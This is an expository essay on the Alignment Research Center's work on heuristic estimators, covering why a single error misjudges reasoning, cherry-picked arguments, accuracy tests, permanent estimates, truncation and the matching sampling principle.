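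3. Researchers can therefore score estimates of an expected output without relying on anyone's intuition about which arguments are good.
4. If one explanation leads to a better score than another, it is the better explanation.

Only the fourth of these is about explanations, while the others are about the numbers that estimators produce. One can therefore accept that estimates can be ranked against the true value and still deny that the explanations behind them can be.

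## Why a sound estimate can be further from the true value

Comparing an estimate with the true value shows how large its error is. On a single problem, the size of the error is not a reliable sign of how good the reasoning was, because correct information can move an estimate away from the true value.

The computation alone determines the true value, but the best estimate also depends on which facts someone has. Two people with different facts can therefore both be right to give different estimates.

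The Alignment Research Center's *Research update* illustrates this with a coin. Someone picks a number p at random between 0 and 1, makes a coin that lands heads with probability p, and flips it. An observer who knows only this procedure should give heads a probability of 1/2. One who knows p should answer p, and one who saw the coin land should answer 1 for heads or 0 for tails. Suppose p was 0.9 and the coin landed tails. Learning p moved the observer's estimate from 0.5 to 0.9, further from the true value of 0, but it would have been foolish to ignore p.

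### A sum of twenty digits

The same thing happens when nothing is random. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, add up the sixth digit after the decimal point in the square roots of the whole numbers from 101 to 120. The sum has a single value, which a computer can find at once. But someone who has not calculated any of the roots has no reason to favor one digit over another, so their best guess for each digit is 4.5, the average of 0 through 9, and their best guess for the sum is 20 × 4.5 = 90.

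The square root of 101 is 10.049875…, so its sixth digit after the decimal point is 5. Replacing one of the 4.5s with this digit changes the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. The digit for 102 is 4, which brings the estimate back to 90. Once all twenty digits are included, the estimate equals the true value, 78.

| Roots calculated | Estimate | Distance from 78 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 12 |
| 1 | 90.5 | 12.5 |
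| 2 | 90 | 12 |
| 4 | 91 | 13 |
| 7 | 77.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 82 | 4 |
| 16 | 90 | 12 |
| 18 | 84 | 6 |
| 20 | 78 | 0 |

After seven roots the estimate is almost exactly right. Nine more correct calculations then move it back to 90. The last four digits are 3, 0, 2 and 1. Four random digits have a total that low only about 2 percent of the time, so nobody who knew just the first sixteen had any reason to expect it.

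A less precise argument can move an estimate further from the true value than a precise one does. If a proof shows only that the digit for 101 is 5, 6, 7 or 8, the best guess for that digit is 6.5, and the estimate rises from 90 to 92.

### Why correct arguments do not always help

In their 2022 paper on the presumption of independence, Christiano and colleagues listed properties that a good heuristic estimator should have, and deliberately left out one that they call monotonic improvement:

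|Ẽ(X, π\*, π₁, …, πₙ) − X| ≤ |Ẽ(X, π₁, …, πₙ) − X|.

Under this property, adding an argument π\* would never increase the error. Proofs behave similarly, since a proof that X lies between two bounds can narrow the range of possible values but never widen it, whoever supplies the proof and for whatever reason. But a heuristic argument can increase the error, and the authors do not expect even an ideal estimator to rule this out.

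One example is the sum A + B + C, where each term is either 1 or −1 and nothing else is known. The best estimate is 0. A proof that A = 1 raises the estimate to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the sum is −1, and the proof has increased the error from 1 to 2.

| B | C | A + B + C | Error of the estimate 0 | Error of the estimate 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
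| −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |

The proof helps in three of the four cases. If all four are equally likely, it reduces the mean squared error from 3 to 2, so anyone who doesn't know B and C should use it. An estimate made without the proof would be closer to the true value in the fourth case, but only by luck.

The same paper gives a more realistic example, estimating the probability that a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Counting fourth powers and presuming independence gives 2.8 percent. Checking that there is no solution in which 6 is the larger of a and b reduces this to 2.3 percent. Counting only solutions without a common factor, since the others are multiples of smaller solutions, reduces it to 1.4 percent. But both sides of the equation tend to fall near the bottom of the range under study, which makes a match more likely and raises the estimate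 to 1.7 percent. Fourth powers also leave a remainder of only 0 or 1 when divided by 5, which raises it to 2.2 percent. Fermat proved in the seventeenth century that there are no solutions, so the last two corrections moved the estimate away from the truth, even though they were as valid as the earlier ones.

The basic method's accuracy also varies between similar equations. For a³ + b³ = c³ it predicts that solutions almost certainly exist, but there are none. For a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ it predicts infinitely many solutions, spread very thinly. Euler conjectured in 1769 that this equation had none, but a counterexample turned up in 1988. Someone who tested the method on only one of these equations would reject it or trust it depending on which one they chose.

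However, the estimate for cubes failed partly because it treated small and large solutions as independent. An algebraic identity turns any solution into a larger one, and further work shows that every large solution would have to come from smaller ones in this way. So if there are no small solutions, there are no large ones either. A large error can come from bad luck in the unknown facts or from a relation the argument overlooked, and we can't tell which from the size of the error on one problem.

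Comparing errors across many problems can help distinguish luck from an overlooked relation, because the effects of luck tend to average out. In another example, Christiano and colleagues consider a graph of points joined by weighted arrows and estimate a total over all round trips that visit every point once. One estimate uses the weights of the arrows leaving each point, another uses the weights of those arriving, and a third combines the two by presuming independence. The combined estimate beats both of the others on many kinds of random graph, but when a few arrows have most of the weight, it does much worse than even the crudest estimate. This repeated failure led them to a relation they had missed. Each point must have exactly one arrow leaving and one arriving, and when the calculation draws arrows at random, drawing the same arrow twice breaks both requirements at once. After they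 corrected for this, the estimate was typically much better than either of the two it combined.

Something similar happens in neural networks. When Wu and colleagues tracked higher-order relations between a network's internal values, their estimates improved in wide networks but could get worse in narrow ones, where the extra terms can add more error than they remove. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because they averaged the errors over several random networks and all the outputs of each.

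### Cherry-picked arguments

Someone can also mislead the estimator with correct proofs by choosing which digits to present. To get a high estimate of the digit sum, they can present only the nine digits that are 5 or more. These add up to 60, and the estimator still assigns 4.5 to each of the other eleven, so the estimate is 109.5. To get a low estimate, they can present only the eleven digits that are 4 or less, which add up to 18 and give an estimate of 58.5.

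An estimator that knew how the arguments had been selected could do much better. If the first person presented every digit of 5 or more, then the other eleven are between 0 and 4 and average about 2, so the estimate should be 60 + 22 = 82. The same reasoning gives 18 + 9 × 7 = 81 for the second selection. Both are close to the true sum of 78. But a heuristic estimator receives only the proofs, which don't contain this information. Christiano and colleagues also want each calculated term to change the estimate of a sum only because it is part of that sum, regardless of how it was chosen. Sampling, by contrast, uses each result as evidence about cases nobody has run, so it has to draw its cases at random.

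One might hope that enough further arguments would undo the damage. With twenty digits they do, once someone has calculated the rest. In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues show that for some infinite sums this never happens. Take

X = f(1)/1^(2/3) + f(2)/2^(2/3) + f(3)/3^(2/3) + …,

where each f(x) is 1 or −1, with no visible pattern, and the only way to learn a value is to calculate it. If the signs behave like fair coin flips, the variance of X is the sum of all the 1/x^(4/3), which is about 3.6. So X is finite, and it is rarely more than 6 away from 0.

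The sizes of the terms, however, add up to infinity, and so do the positive terms alone. Among the first N terms, the positive ones add up to roughly

1.5 · N^(1/3) − 1.2,

which is about 100 when N is 300,000. So by presenting some 150,000 correct calculations, all of positive terms, someone can push the estimate to about 100. An opponent can then present the negative terms among the first 2.4 million and push it down to about −100. There are always enough terms left to push it back, so the estimate never has to settle, even though X never changes.

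Alternating debate does not fix this. Let f(x) now be 2 with probability 1/3 and −1 with probability 2/3, so that it still averages 0. One debater argues for a high value and the other for a low one, and each presents the most helpful remaining term on their turn. After k turns each, the first debater has used the 2s among roughly the first 3k terms, while the second has used the −1s among only the first 1.5k, because −1s are twice as common. The estimator has therefore received every term up to 1.5k, but only the 2s between 1.5k and 3k. With the same exponent of 2/3, this raises the estimate by about 0.6 · k^(1/3), which is about 60 after a million turns each and grows without limit. The true sum is again finite, and rarely more than 8 away from 0.

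Even when X is proven to lie within a fixed range, an estimate of it can keep moving from one end of the range to the other. Christiano and colleagues return to the series of 1s and −1s and cut off its running total at −1 and 1, so the long-run value must lie between them. If someone presents terms that add up to less than −100, the rest would have to add up to more than 99 to bring the total above −1. With a variance of at most 3.6, the chance of that is below 0.1 percent, so a reasonable estimate is close to −1. Someone else can then present enough positive terms to bring the total above 100, which moves the estimate to nearly 1, and these swings can continue forever.

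### How far the problem reaches

Christiano and colleagues conclude that one should be careful with arguments from untrusted sources, and that making a robust estimate would require beliefs about how those arguments were selected. For example, if someone chose an argument to make the estimate as high as possible, their failure to find a stronger one is informative. Christiano and colleagues still think an estimate is a reasonable belief given its arguments when nobody has cherry-picked them.

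They also reply that the problem seems limited to "poorly behaved" quantities. The series above are poorly behaved because the sizes of their terms add up to infinity. If the terms were 1/x² instead, all those after the first thousand would add up to less than 0.001, so once the first thousand were known, no selection could move the estimate by more than that. They suspect that some general condition of this kind would make estimates settle, but they don't know how to state it, and they are disappointed that a provable bound is not enough. It matters a lot whether they are right, because their proposed test lets an opponent supply some of the arguments. If subtler cherry-picking worked on arbitrary quantities, they write, it would "call into question the entire project".

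Expected outputs look safer in one respect. In an average over 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely inputs, each run counts for only 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so nobody could carry out enough selected runs to change the estimate noticeably. But useful arguments about circuits and networks mostly concern relations between internal values, and a single relation can change an estimate a great deal, as the shared bit did in the three-bit circuit. The paper has no theorem ruling out a selection of true relations that keeps such an estimate wrong for a very long time.

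Wu and colleagues expect that if an adversary picks a network's weights, a good estimate will probably require access to the process that selected them.

ARC's more recent plans may leave less room for selecting arguments to suit a particular answer. In a 2026 comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a critical series by a former employee, an ARC researcher describes producing a single explanation of the whole network during training. For a network with a trillion parameters, the explanation would also have roughly a trillion parameters and should help with typical questions about the network. Nobody would choose it to push one particular estimate up or down, although very specific questions might still need extra advice.

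### Grading a weather forecaster

Single results can mislead in weather forecasting too. A forecaster who gives a 70 percent chance of rain on a day that stays dry has not necessarily made a mistake. Suppose it rains on 70 percent of days like this one, and a rival always gives 20 percent. The rival will be closer to the outcome on the dry days, about three in ten. But over a hundred such days, if they are independent, the chance that the rival has the lower mean squared error is less than one in a million.

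Meteorologists distinguish a forecast's consistency from its quality. In a 1993 essay cited by the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, Allan Murphy called a forecast consistent if it matches the forecaster's best judgment and high-quality if it matches what happened. Brooks and Doswell (1996) compared forecasts with observations and noted that they could not say anything about consistency. An error on the digit sum likewise measures quality in Murphy's sense, but it doesn't show whether 90 was the best estimate for someone who knew sixteen of the digits.

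A long record can also mislead if someone controls what the forecaster sees. A good forecaster who receives readings only from weather stations where the pressure is falling will predict too much rain, day after day. Averaging will reveal the error, but the selection of readings caused it. Comparing two forecasters requires giving them the same readings, or at least readings chosen by the same rule.

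This qualifies the third premise of the argument. Researchers can measure the error of an estimate without any intuition about which arguments are good, but that error does not measure the quality of the reasoning behind the estimate. To score the estimator, they have to average over many problems and specify who or what supplies the arguments. The score then depends on the choice of problems. Christiano and colleagues noted in 2022 that one could try to show that a method is sound by testing it on random circuits from some distribution, but that the results would be specific to that distribution and might not apply to any realistic circuit.

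## Scoring an estimator by its average errors

Averaging an estimator's errors over many problems tends to cancel out bad luck but not a consistent mistake in reasoning. If a forecaster's temperature forecasts are two degrees too low day after day, she could improve them by adding two degrees. In 2024 Christiano and colleagues tried to build a formal test on this observation. They started from the informal principle of unpredictable errors, under which a heuristic estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

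The aim was to rely less on intuition. Alignment Research Center explains in its summary of the paper that a list of formal properties turns the search for an estimator into the mathematical question of whether any fast algorithm has all of them. Without such a list, researchers have to answer "vague subjective questions" about what a reasonable estimator would do. Two properties from 2022 had held up well: linearity, which requires that estimates add up, and respect for proofs, which requires that a proof that a quantity is at least 0 be enough to keep its estimate from being negative. These two are not enough, because one algorithm for boolean circuits satisfies both even though its estimates change when someone adds an argument that contains no information.

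### Errors the estimator itself could predict

The principle comes from probability theory. People who reason by the rules of probability cannot expect new evidence to move their estimate in a particular direction, because if they did, they would already have moved it. To state this for estimators, write Y for the quantity, Π for a set of arguments, and Π′ for a smaller set taken from Π. An estimator is a program, so its output is itself a number that one can ask it to estimate. The property called iterated estimation is

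Ẽ(Ẽ(Y, Π), Π′) = Ẽ(Y, Π′).

In the digit-sum example, the estimate is 90.5 once the estimator has the digit for 101. Based on that information alone, the prediction for the estimate after the digit for 102 arrives should also be 90.5. The next estimate turns out to be 90, but nothing about the first digit made a fall more likely than a rise.

A second property, error orthogonality, covers errors that one could predict from the estimate of something else. For any other quantity X, and any sets Π₁ and Π₂ taken from Π, it requires

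Ẽ((Y − Ẽ(Y, Π)) · Ẽ(X, Π₁), Π₂) = 0.

The first factor is the error in the estimate of Y, and the second is the estimate of X. If their product had a positive expected value, a high estimate of X would suggest that the estimate of Y was too low, and one could improve the estimate of Y by adding a small multiple of the estimate of X.

The condition that Π₁ and Π₂ come from Π matters. Let X be the digit for 101, let Π and Π₁ be empty, and let Π₂ contain the calculation of that digit. The estimates are 90 for Y and 4.5 for X, but given the digit, the expected value of Y is 90.5. The expected product is therefore 0.5 × 4.5 = 2.25 instead of 0. Predicting this error requires information that the estimate of Y did not use, so the error is not a fault in the estimate.

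Both properties turned out to be hard to use. A programmer could satisfy iterated estimation by adding a special case that checks whether a quantity has the form Ẽ(Y, Π) and, if so, returns Ẽ(Y, Π′). The estimator would then pass the test however bad its other estimates were. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether this trick would still work for an estimator that also had to be linear and respect proofs. Even the simplest equation derived from these properties also contains the estimator's own code, so it doesn't directly constrain the estimate for a simple circuit.

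### Accuracy over a distribution of problems

Their way around this was to replace the outer estimate with a real average. Choose a distribution of problems, each with a true value Y, and let f(Y) be the estimate. Let X be some other number that one can calculate for each problem, called a predictor. The estimator is X-accurate if

E[(Y − f(Y)) · X] = 0,

where the average runs over the distribution of problems. If X is always 1, this requires the errors to average out to zero. If X is f(Y) itself, the errors must be uncorrelated with the estimates, and the estimator is then self-accurate. An estimator that is accurate for every predictor in a set is multiaccurate, a term from research on fairness in algorithms.

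Accuracy has a simple connection to mean squared error. If one adds c times X to the estimate, the mean squared error becomes

E[(Y − f)²] − 2c · E[(Y − f)X] + c² · E[X²].

The mean squared error of f + cX is lowest at c = E[(Y − f)X] / E[X²], which is zero exactly when f is X-accurate. So an estimator is X-accurate if adding a multiple of X would not reduce its mean squared error. The Alignment Research Center describes such an estimator as having "the right amount of X".

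The paper's example is Y = 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The estimator 3c₂ has the right average and is self-accurate, but it is not c₁-accurate, because E[2c₁ · c₁] is 2 rather than 0. The formula above corrects this by adding 2c₁, which makes the estimate exactly equal to Y.

| Estimator | Errors average zero | c₁-accurate | Self-accurate | Mean squared error |
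|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | no | yes | 13 |
| 3c₂ | yes | no | yes | 4 |
| 2c₁ | yes | yes | yes | 9 |
| 2c₁ + 6c₂ | yes | yes | no | 9 |
| 2c₁ + 3c₂ | yes | yes | yes | 0 |

The estimator 2c₁, in the third row, passes all three tests, yet its mean squared error is more than twice that of 3c₂, which fails one of them. Accuracy rules out certain easy improvements, but an estimator can pass the tests and still miss most of what there is to know.

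Linear regression is the standard way to get an accurate estimator. It finds the weighted sum of several predictors that has the lowest mean squared error. Changing the weight on any predictor cannot lower that error, so the sum is accurate for each predictor and for itself. No other weighted sum of the same predictors is accurate for all of them.

This suggested a solution to a problem that had been open since 2022, how to merge several arguments into one estimate. Each argument gives an estimate, and regression sets their weights, so nobody has to judge which argument is more convincing. Finding the weights requires the averages, over the distribution, of the product of each pair of predictors and the product of each predictor with Y. The paper's two case studies test whether one can calculate these averages and whether the merged estimates are good.

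### The product of jointly normal variables

Suppose n random numbers Z₁, …, Zₙ jointly follow a bell curve, each averages 0, and we know the covariance of every pair. Because each average is 0, the covariance of Z₁ and Z₂, written Σ₁₂, is the average of their product. The problem is to find the average of all n numbers multiplied together. Christiano and colleagues chose this problem as one of the simplest for which both the exact answer and good approximations seem out of reach. The same difficulty arises in any circuit that multiplies its internal values.

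The answer is a sum over pairings, which are the ways of dividing the n numbers into pairs. Each pairing contributes the product of its covariances. Four numbers have three pairings:

E[Z₁Z₂Z₃Z₄] = Σ₁₂Σ₃₄ + Σ₁₃Σ₂₄ + Σ₁₄Σ₂₃.

Twenty numbers can be paired up in 654,729,075 ways. A natural estimate adds up only some of these pairings, and a good choice covers many of them with little computation. For example, one can divide the twenty numbers into five groups of four and pair them only within groups. Each group has three pairings, so multiplying the five groups' three-term sums covers 3⁵ = 243 pairings at once.

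The problems are generated by drawing the covariances independently from a standard normal distribution. The contributions of different pairings are then uncorrelated and each has variance 1, so an estimate's mean squared error equals the number of pairings it leaves out.

Suppose two arguments each give such an estimate. Adding the estimates would count the pairings they share twice, so the regression weights depend on the overlap. If each estimate covers *a* pairings and they share *c*, each gets the weight *a*/(*a* + *c*). For example, with four numbers, suppose one estimate covers the first and second pairings and the other covers the second and third. Both weights are then 2/3, and the merged estimate counts the three pairings 2/3, 4/3 and 2/3 times. Its mean squared error is 3 × (1/3)² = 1/3, compared with 1 for either estimate alone.

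In larger problems the overlap can be very hard to calculate even when both estimates are easy. The proof turns a formula from the counting problem #3-SAT into two sets of pairings. The first set has one pairing for each way of setting the formula's variables to true or false. The second has one for each way of satisfying every clause separately. Each clause can be satisfied in seven ways, and different clauses may give the same variable different values. A pairing is in both sets exactly when it corresponds to a single setting of the variables that satisfies the whole formula. The size of the overlap is therefore the number of solutions, and calculating it is #P-hard.

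This applies to weighted sums of the two estimates. A more complicated way of combining them might still be both fast and accurate, although the authors conjecture that no such method exists.

They also tried an approximate method that draws random pairings from the first set, checks how many are also in the second, and runs the regression with the estimated overlap. They prove that this gives an approximately accurate estimator with high probability, but the running time depends on how similar the estimates are. Their bound on the number of samples grows as 1/σ⁴, where σ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of correlations between the estimates. For two estimates with a positive correlation r, σ is 1 − r. If each covers a million pairings and they share all but one, σ is a millionth and 1/σ⁴ is 10²⁴.

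Averaging two near-duplicates like these would lose almost nothing, but with many predictors, an exact merge may need exponentially large weights. Ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, would probably remove the dependence on σ, but the authors expect that the result might not be self-accurate. They want to keep that requirement because their definition of approximate accuracy allows larger discrepancies for larger estimates, so without it a program that returned enormous random numbers could pass. It therefore remains unknown whether a fast approximate merge exists in general.

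### The permanent of a matrix

The second problem is about the permanent, a number defined for any square matrix (a table of numbers). To calculate it, you choose one entry from each row so that no two are in the same column, multiply them, and add up the products for all possible choices. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent is ad + bc. The determinant, ad − bc, looks almost the same and is easy to calculate even for large matrices, but the permanent is #P-hard to calculate even if every entry is 0 or 1.

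Christiano and colleagues consider three estimates, each based on a different presumption of independence:

- The row estimate draws one entry at random from each row and ignores the rule about columns. It equals n!/nⁿ times the product of the row sums.
- The column estimate does the same with columns.
- The matrix estimate draws n entries from anywhere and ignores both rules. It equals n!/n²ⁿ times the nth power of the sum of all entries.

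Every matrix entry comes from a standard normal distribution, which makes the regression weights easy to calculate. For three-by-three matrices, they are 41/47 (about 0.87) for the row and column estimates and −14/47 (about −0.30) for the matrix estimate. Over this distribution, merging the estimates reduces the error, as it should. The regression has a mean squared error of 3.76, compared with 4.67 for the row estimate alone and 6 for always guessing 0.

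The negative weight can make the regression's estimate negative when the matrix estimate is much larger than the other two, even though the permanent of a matrix without negative entries can't be negative. The paper's example is a matrix of zeros with a single 1, where the row and column estimates are both 0.

There is also a natural way to merge the estimates without regression. Start with the matrix estimate, which ignores both rules. The ratio of the row estimate to the matrix estimate is a correction for the rule about rows, and the ratio of the column estimate to the matrix estimate is a correction for the rule about columns. Presuming that the two corrections are independent and applying both gives

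row estimate × column estimate / matrix estimate.

This is never negative for a matrix without negative entries. But the matrix estimate can draw the same entry twice, so it has the same flaw as the 2022 estimate for round trips on a graph. A version that draws n different entries fixes this. The table gives the results for three small matrices.

| | All entries 1 | Entries 1 to 9 in order | One 10, eight 0.1s |
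|---|---|---|---|
| True permanent | 6 | 450 | 0.204 |
| Row estimate | 6 | 480 | 0.204 |
| Column estimate | 6 | 720 | 0.204 |
| Matrix estimate | 6 | 750 | 10.4 |
| Regression | 8.7 | 823 | −2.7 |
| Row × column / matrix | 6 | 461 | 0.004 |
| Same, with different entries | 6 | 512 | 0.204 |

The strangest result is in the first column, where all three estimates are exactly right at 6 but the regression merges them into 8.7. In the last column, the simpler version of the natural merge is about fifty times too small, but it is positive.

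Yet of the two, only the regression passes the accuracy tests. Christiano and colleagues know of no natural distribution over which the natural merge is even right on average. Over the distribution they chose, its mean squared error is infinite, because it divides by a sum of positive and negative entries that can be almost zero. The Alignment Research Center says accuracy and the natural merge conflict because accuracy is about what one could add to an estimate, whereas the merge works by multiplication.

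### Whether intuition overruled the number

The researchers concluded that accuracy did not adequately formalize their principle, and they had no alternative to propose. One could read this as trusting intuition over an objective test, since they rejected the criterion after the regression satisfied it but gave answers that looked wrong. The logicians did much the same after the shooting problem.

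The hardness result does not fit this reading, since it is a theorem, but it needs careful interpretation. The exact expected output of a circuit is also #P-hard to compute, and nobody rejects it as a target for that reason, since an estimate can be useful without reaching the true value. Exact accuracy, however, was supposed to be a property of good estimators, and if no fast program has it, it can't help anyone choose between fast programs. Approximate accuracy still could, and whether a fast program can achieve it is an open problem.

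The negative estimates are a better test of the reading, and here the true value takes the side of intuition. Suppose Y is at least 0 and the estimate g is negative. Then

(Y − g)² = Y² − 2Yg + g² > Y²,

because −2Yg cannot be negative and g² is positive. Replacing the negative estimate with 0 therefore always reduces the squared error, whatever Y is. For the matrix with one 10, it reduces the squared error from 8.6 to 0.04. Nobody needs a view about good reasoning to reject the estimate of −2.7.

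Regression leaves room for this easy improvement because it minimizes mean squared error only among weighted sums of the predictors. The improved estimator isn't a weighted sum, since it replaces negative estimates with 0 when the entries are nonnegative. But it fails the accuracy test. The regression was right on average over the distribution, and the change raises some of its estimates and lowers none, so the new estimates are too high on average. Subtracting a small constant would correct this, but it would make the estimates that had just become 0 negative again.

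Accuracy was therefore the wrong measure, because it scores a change as harmful even when the change brings some estimates closer to the truth and makes none worse. Mean squared error would have scored the change as an improvement, which matches intuition.

The choice of distribution explains much of the rest. When each entry is equally likely to be positive or negative, only one three-by-three matrix in 512 has no negative entries, and for ten-by-ten matrices the share is 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Bad estimates for such matrices hardly affect an average over the whole distribution. A regression fitted to matrices with entries close to 1 would need weights that add up to about 1, so it would no longer turn three 6s into 8.7. Squared error also depends on which matrices are used. The regression has the lower error on average over the authors' distribution, but the natural merge has the lower error on the first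 two matrices in the table.

Christiano and colleagues call this arbitrariness perhaps the greatest limitation of accuracy. They want an estimate that depends on what someone knows about one particular quantity, not on a population of similar quantities. This aim goes beyond any finding about errors, since someone who cared only about scores could choose the distribution that matters in practice and accept that the ranking of estimators depends on it.

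They also describe an artificial estimator that might pass every test. It returns the same fixed number for all matrices without negative entries and uses adjusted regression weights for all others. They reject it because it ignores all three arguments exactly where the natural merge works. Scoring the matrices without negative entries separately would again support their judgment, since no single number is close to all of 6, 450 and 0.204. But someone has to choose that separate score, and they looked there because they had already found the estimates unreasonable.

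### Truncated estimates

Intuition and squared error come apart over what to do with a negative estimate once everyone agrees that it is wrong. The 2022 paper had already run into this with cumulant propagation, a method that tracks only the relations an explanation specifies between a circuit's internal values and treats the others as zero. Suppose A, B and C each have mean 0 and variance 1, the covariance of A and B is 0.9, that of B and C is also 0.9, and nobody has calculated the covariance of A and C. The method fills in 0 and gets

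E[(A − 2B + C)²] = 1 + 4 + 1 − 3.6 − 3.6 + 0 = −1.2,

although a square is never negative.

The obvious repair is truncation, which returns 0 whenever an estimate is negative and there is a proof that the quantity is nonnegative. This satisfies respect for proofs and, by the inequality above, always reduces the squared error. Christiano and colleagues agree that 0 is better than a negative number, but they call the repair "highly unsatisfying" for three reasons.

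Truncation discards all the information that went into the estimate. In a similar example with five quantities in a chain, the method gives −2.2, which truncation also turns into 0. Filling the gaps with the least structured distribution that fits the known covariances distinguishes the two cases. The missing covariance of A and C is then 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the estimates become 0.42 for the first example and about 1.06 for the second.

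An estimate of 0 is also implausible in itself, because it lies at the edge of what is possible and assumes that the untracked terms exactly cancel the tracked ones. In the example with A, B and C, 0 is impossible, because two covariances of 0.9 force the third to be at least 0.62, which puts the true value between 0.04 and 0.8.

Finally, a simple version of truncation breaks linearity. The estimates of the separate terms still add up to −1.2, but the estimate of the whole is now 0.

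None of these complaints is about the size of the error, but mean squared error can support the first one later if someone finds an estimator that uses the discarded information and gets closer to the truth. Such an estimator is known for the small example, where its estimate of 0.42 is closer than 0 whenever the true value is above 0.21. For higher-order relations, Christiano and colleagues know of no fast method that uses the discarded information to get closer. In those cases mean squared error ranks truncation above the raw estimate and gives no reason to be dissatisfied with truncation. They are dissatisfied because they believe that reasoning which keeps the information ought to do better, and they write that a failure to find such an estimator would call some of their optimism into question.

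A score can partly reward linearity if it covers several related quantities. Truncation leaves the estimated covariance of A and C at 0. Raising that estimate to 0.62 and the estimate of the whole to 0.04 makes them consistent and reduces both errors, whatever the true covariance is. But scoring only a network's final output gives no credit for consistent estimates of its parts.

In 2025 Alignment Research Center set out to estimate the outputs of networks better than random sampling does, a goal it describes as more concrete than its earlier ones. Its later method for wide random networks is a form of cumulant propagation, the same procedure that gives −1.2 for a square. The basic algorithm had not changed since 2022, but the center reports that several new details were essential for a low mean squared error, and that it found them only because it had started trying to outperform sampling.

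## Scoring an estimator against sampling at equal cost

Under the standard that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) adopted in 2025, an estimator is good enough if it is at least as accurate as sampling in the same running time. ARC says it previously had no benchmark for judging its progress or deciding when a method was good enough. It considers the standard philosophically justified because it believes that reasoning from structure should be able to match sampling. It also considers the standard concrete, because a proof or an experiment can show whether a method meets it, and useful, because a method that meets it could estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

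### The matching sampling principle

ARC conjectures that mechanistic estimates can always meet this standard, and calls the conjecture the matching sampling principle. The formal statement uses these symbols:

- M_θ is a network with architecture M and weights θ. Its input has two parts, c and x, both strings of random bits.
- c is the context, which stays fixed while one averages the output over x.
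- π is an explanation of the network's structure.
- ε is the tolerance, a positive number that sets both the time limit and the permitted error.
- G is the estimator, which takes θ, π, c and ε and returns a number.

The conjecture is that every architecture M has an estimator G, and all weights θ have an explanation π at most a constant factor longer than θ, such that G meets three conditions for every ε:

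1. It runs in time at most a constant times Time(M_θ)/ε², where Time(M_θ) is the time that one run of the network takes.
2. Its squared error, averaged over random contexts, satisfies

 E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x M_θ(c, x)].

3. It is mechanistic, a word that still has no formal definition.

Both bounds come from sampling. The time limit is long enough to run the network on about 1/ε² random inputs, and the average of that many outputs has a mean squared error of ε² times the output's variance. If ε = 0.01, the estimator can take as long as about 10,000 runs of the network, and its mean squared error can be at most 0.0001 times the variance.

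Averaging over contexts stops π from simply stating the answer, because a short explanation cannot contain the answers for all contexts. ARC does not require a good estimate for every context, because a context c could encode a program. Since π cannot depend on c, it could not explain the worst such program in advance.

To show why the conjecture is plausible, ARC describes a circuit with a hundred input bits. Presuming independence gives an average output of 0.5, but the true average is about 0.49, and the gap is too large to be chance. About 10,000 random runs would be enough to detect it. If the gap arises because gates share inputs, as in the three-bit circuit, an explanation can list the shared inputs, and the estimator can correct for them without running the circuit. Or it may be that only the first ten bits affect the output, and the circuit happens to return 1 on 49 percent of their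 1,024 settings. The explanation then only needs to list those ten bits, and the estimator can run all 1,024 settings and get the exact answer in about a tenth of the time that sampling takes.

If there isn't time for 1,024 runs, the estimator can do as many as possible and count each remaining output as 1/2. Suppose it does 512 runs, and the outputs behave like fair coin flips. Its mean squared error is then 512 × 1/4 / 1024², or 1/8192, while a random sample of 512 runs has a mean squared error of 1/4 / 512, or 1/2048. Knowing the structure therefore reduces the error by a factor of four, and by more at any other number of runs in this example. ARC expects many problems to have a range of budgets in which the best mechanistic estimate is only slightly better than sampling, so the principle only requires the estimator to match sampling.

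The argument assumes that every large gap has either a cause that a short explanation can describe or a random remainder that the estimator has time to check. Nobody has proved this conjecture, and Wu and colleagues call it bold. If it is true, one could, for instance, estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another by reasoning about the rules and the networks' strategies, without having them play.

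The stronger conjecture, that mechanistic estimates can always strictly beat sampling, required the estimates to have a finite "cumulative squared error". A natural reading is the sum of the mean squared errors at budgets of one run, two runs, three runs and so on. For sampling, this sum is the variance times 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite. Hilton and colleagues call the improvement needed to make it finite a logarithmic speedup. They achieved it for several problems, including estimating the fraction of settings that satisfy a random logical formula. An internal OpenAI model produced the counterexample that refuted the general claim, during a collaboration between ARC and OpenAI.

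### Finding the explanation during training

A good explanation is of little use if nobody can find it. The Alignment Research Center therefore has a second version of the principle, called "train and explain". A training algorithm T turns a random seed s, which fixes the initial weights and the choice of training data, into the weights T(s). An explaining algorithm, written here as Expl, turns the same seed into an explanation. For every T there must be an Expl that takes at most a constant factor longer than T, and condition 2 becomes

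E_{c,s}[(G(T(s), Expl(s), c, ε) − E_x[M_{T(s)}(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_{c,s}[Var_x M_{T(s)}(c, x)].

The average is now over training runs as well as contexts. Because Expl has the same seed, it can follow the training step by step and record structure as it develops. If explaining took as long as training, the total time would double, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

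Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center gives a reason from cryptography for watching training instead of only inspecting the finished weights. Most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no fast method can learn anything from the new code except its outputs. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, analyzing the weights alone would be hopeless.

### Random half-spaces

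ARC first succeeded under the new standard on a problem about random directions, which has no structure to explain and so needs no π. Each of k random directions v₁, …, v_k in n-dimensional space defines a half-space, the set of points on its side of the origin. The problem is to estimate the probability that a random point x lies in all k half-spaces. This is also the probability that every neuron is active in a one-layer ReLU network with those directions as its weights.

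Each half-space contains half of all points, so the presumption of independence gives 2⁻ᵏ. This ignores how the half-spaces overlap. For example, if two directions are 60 degrees apart, the probability that x lies in both half-spaces is 1/3 instead of 1/4.

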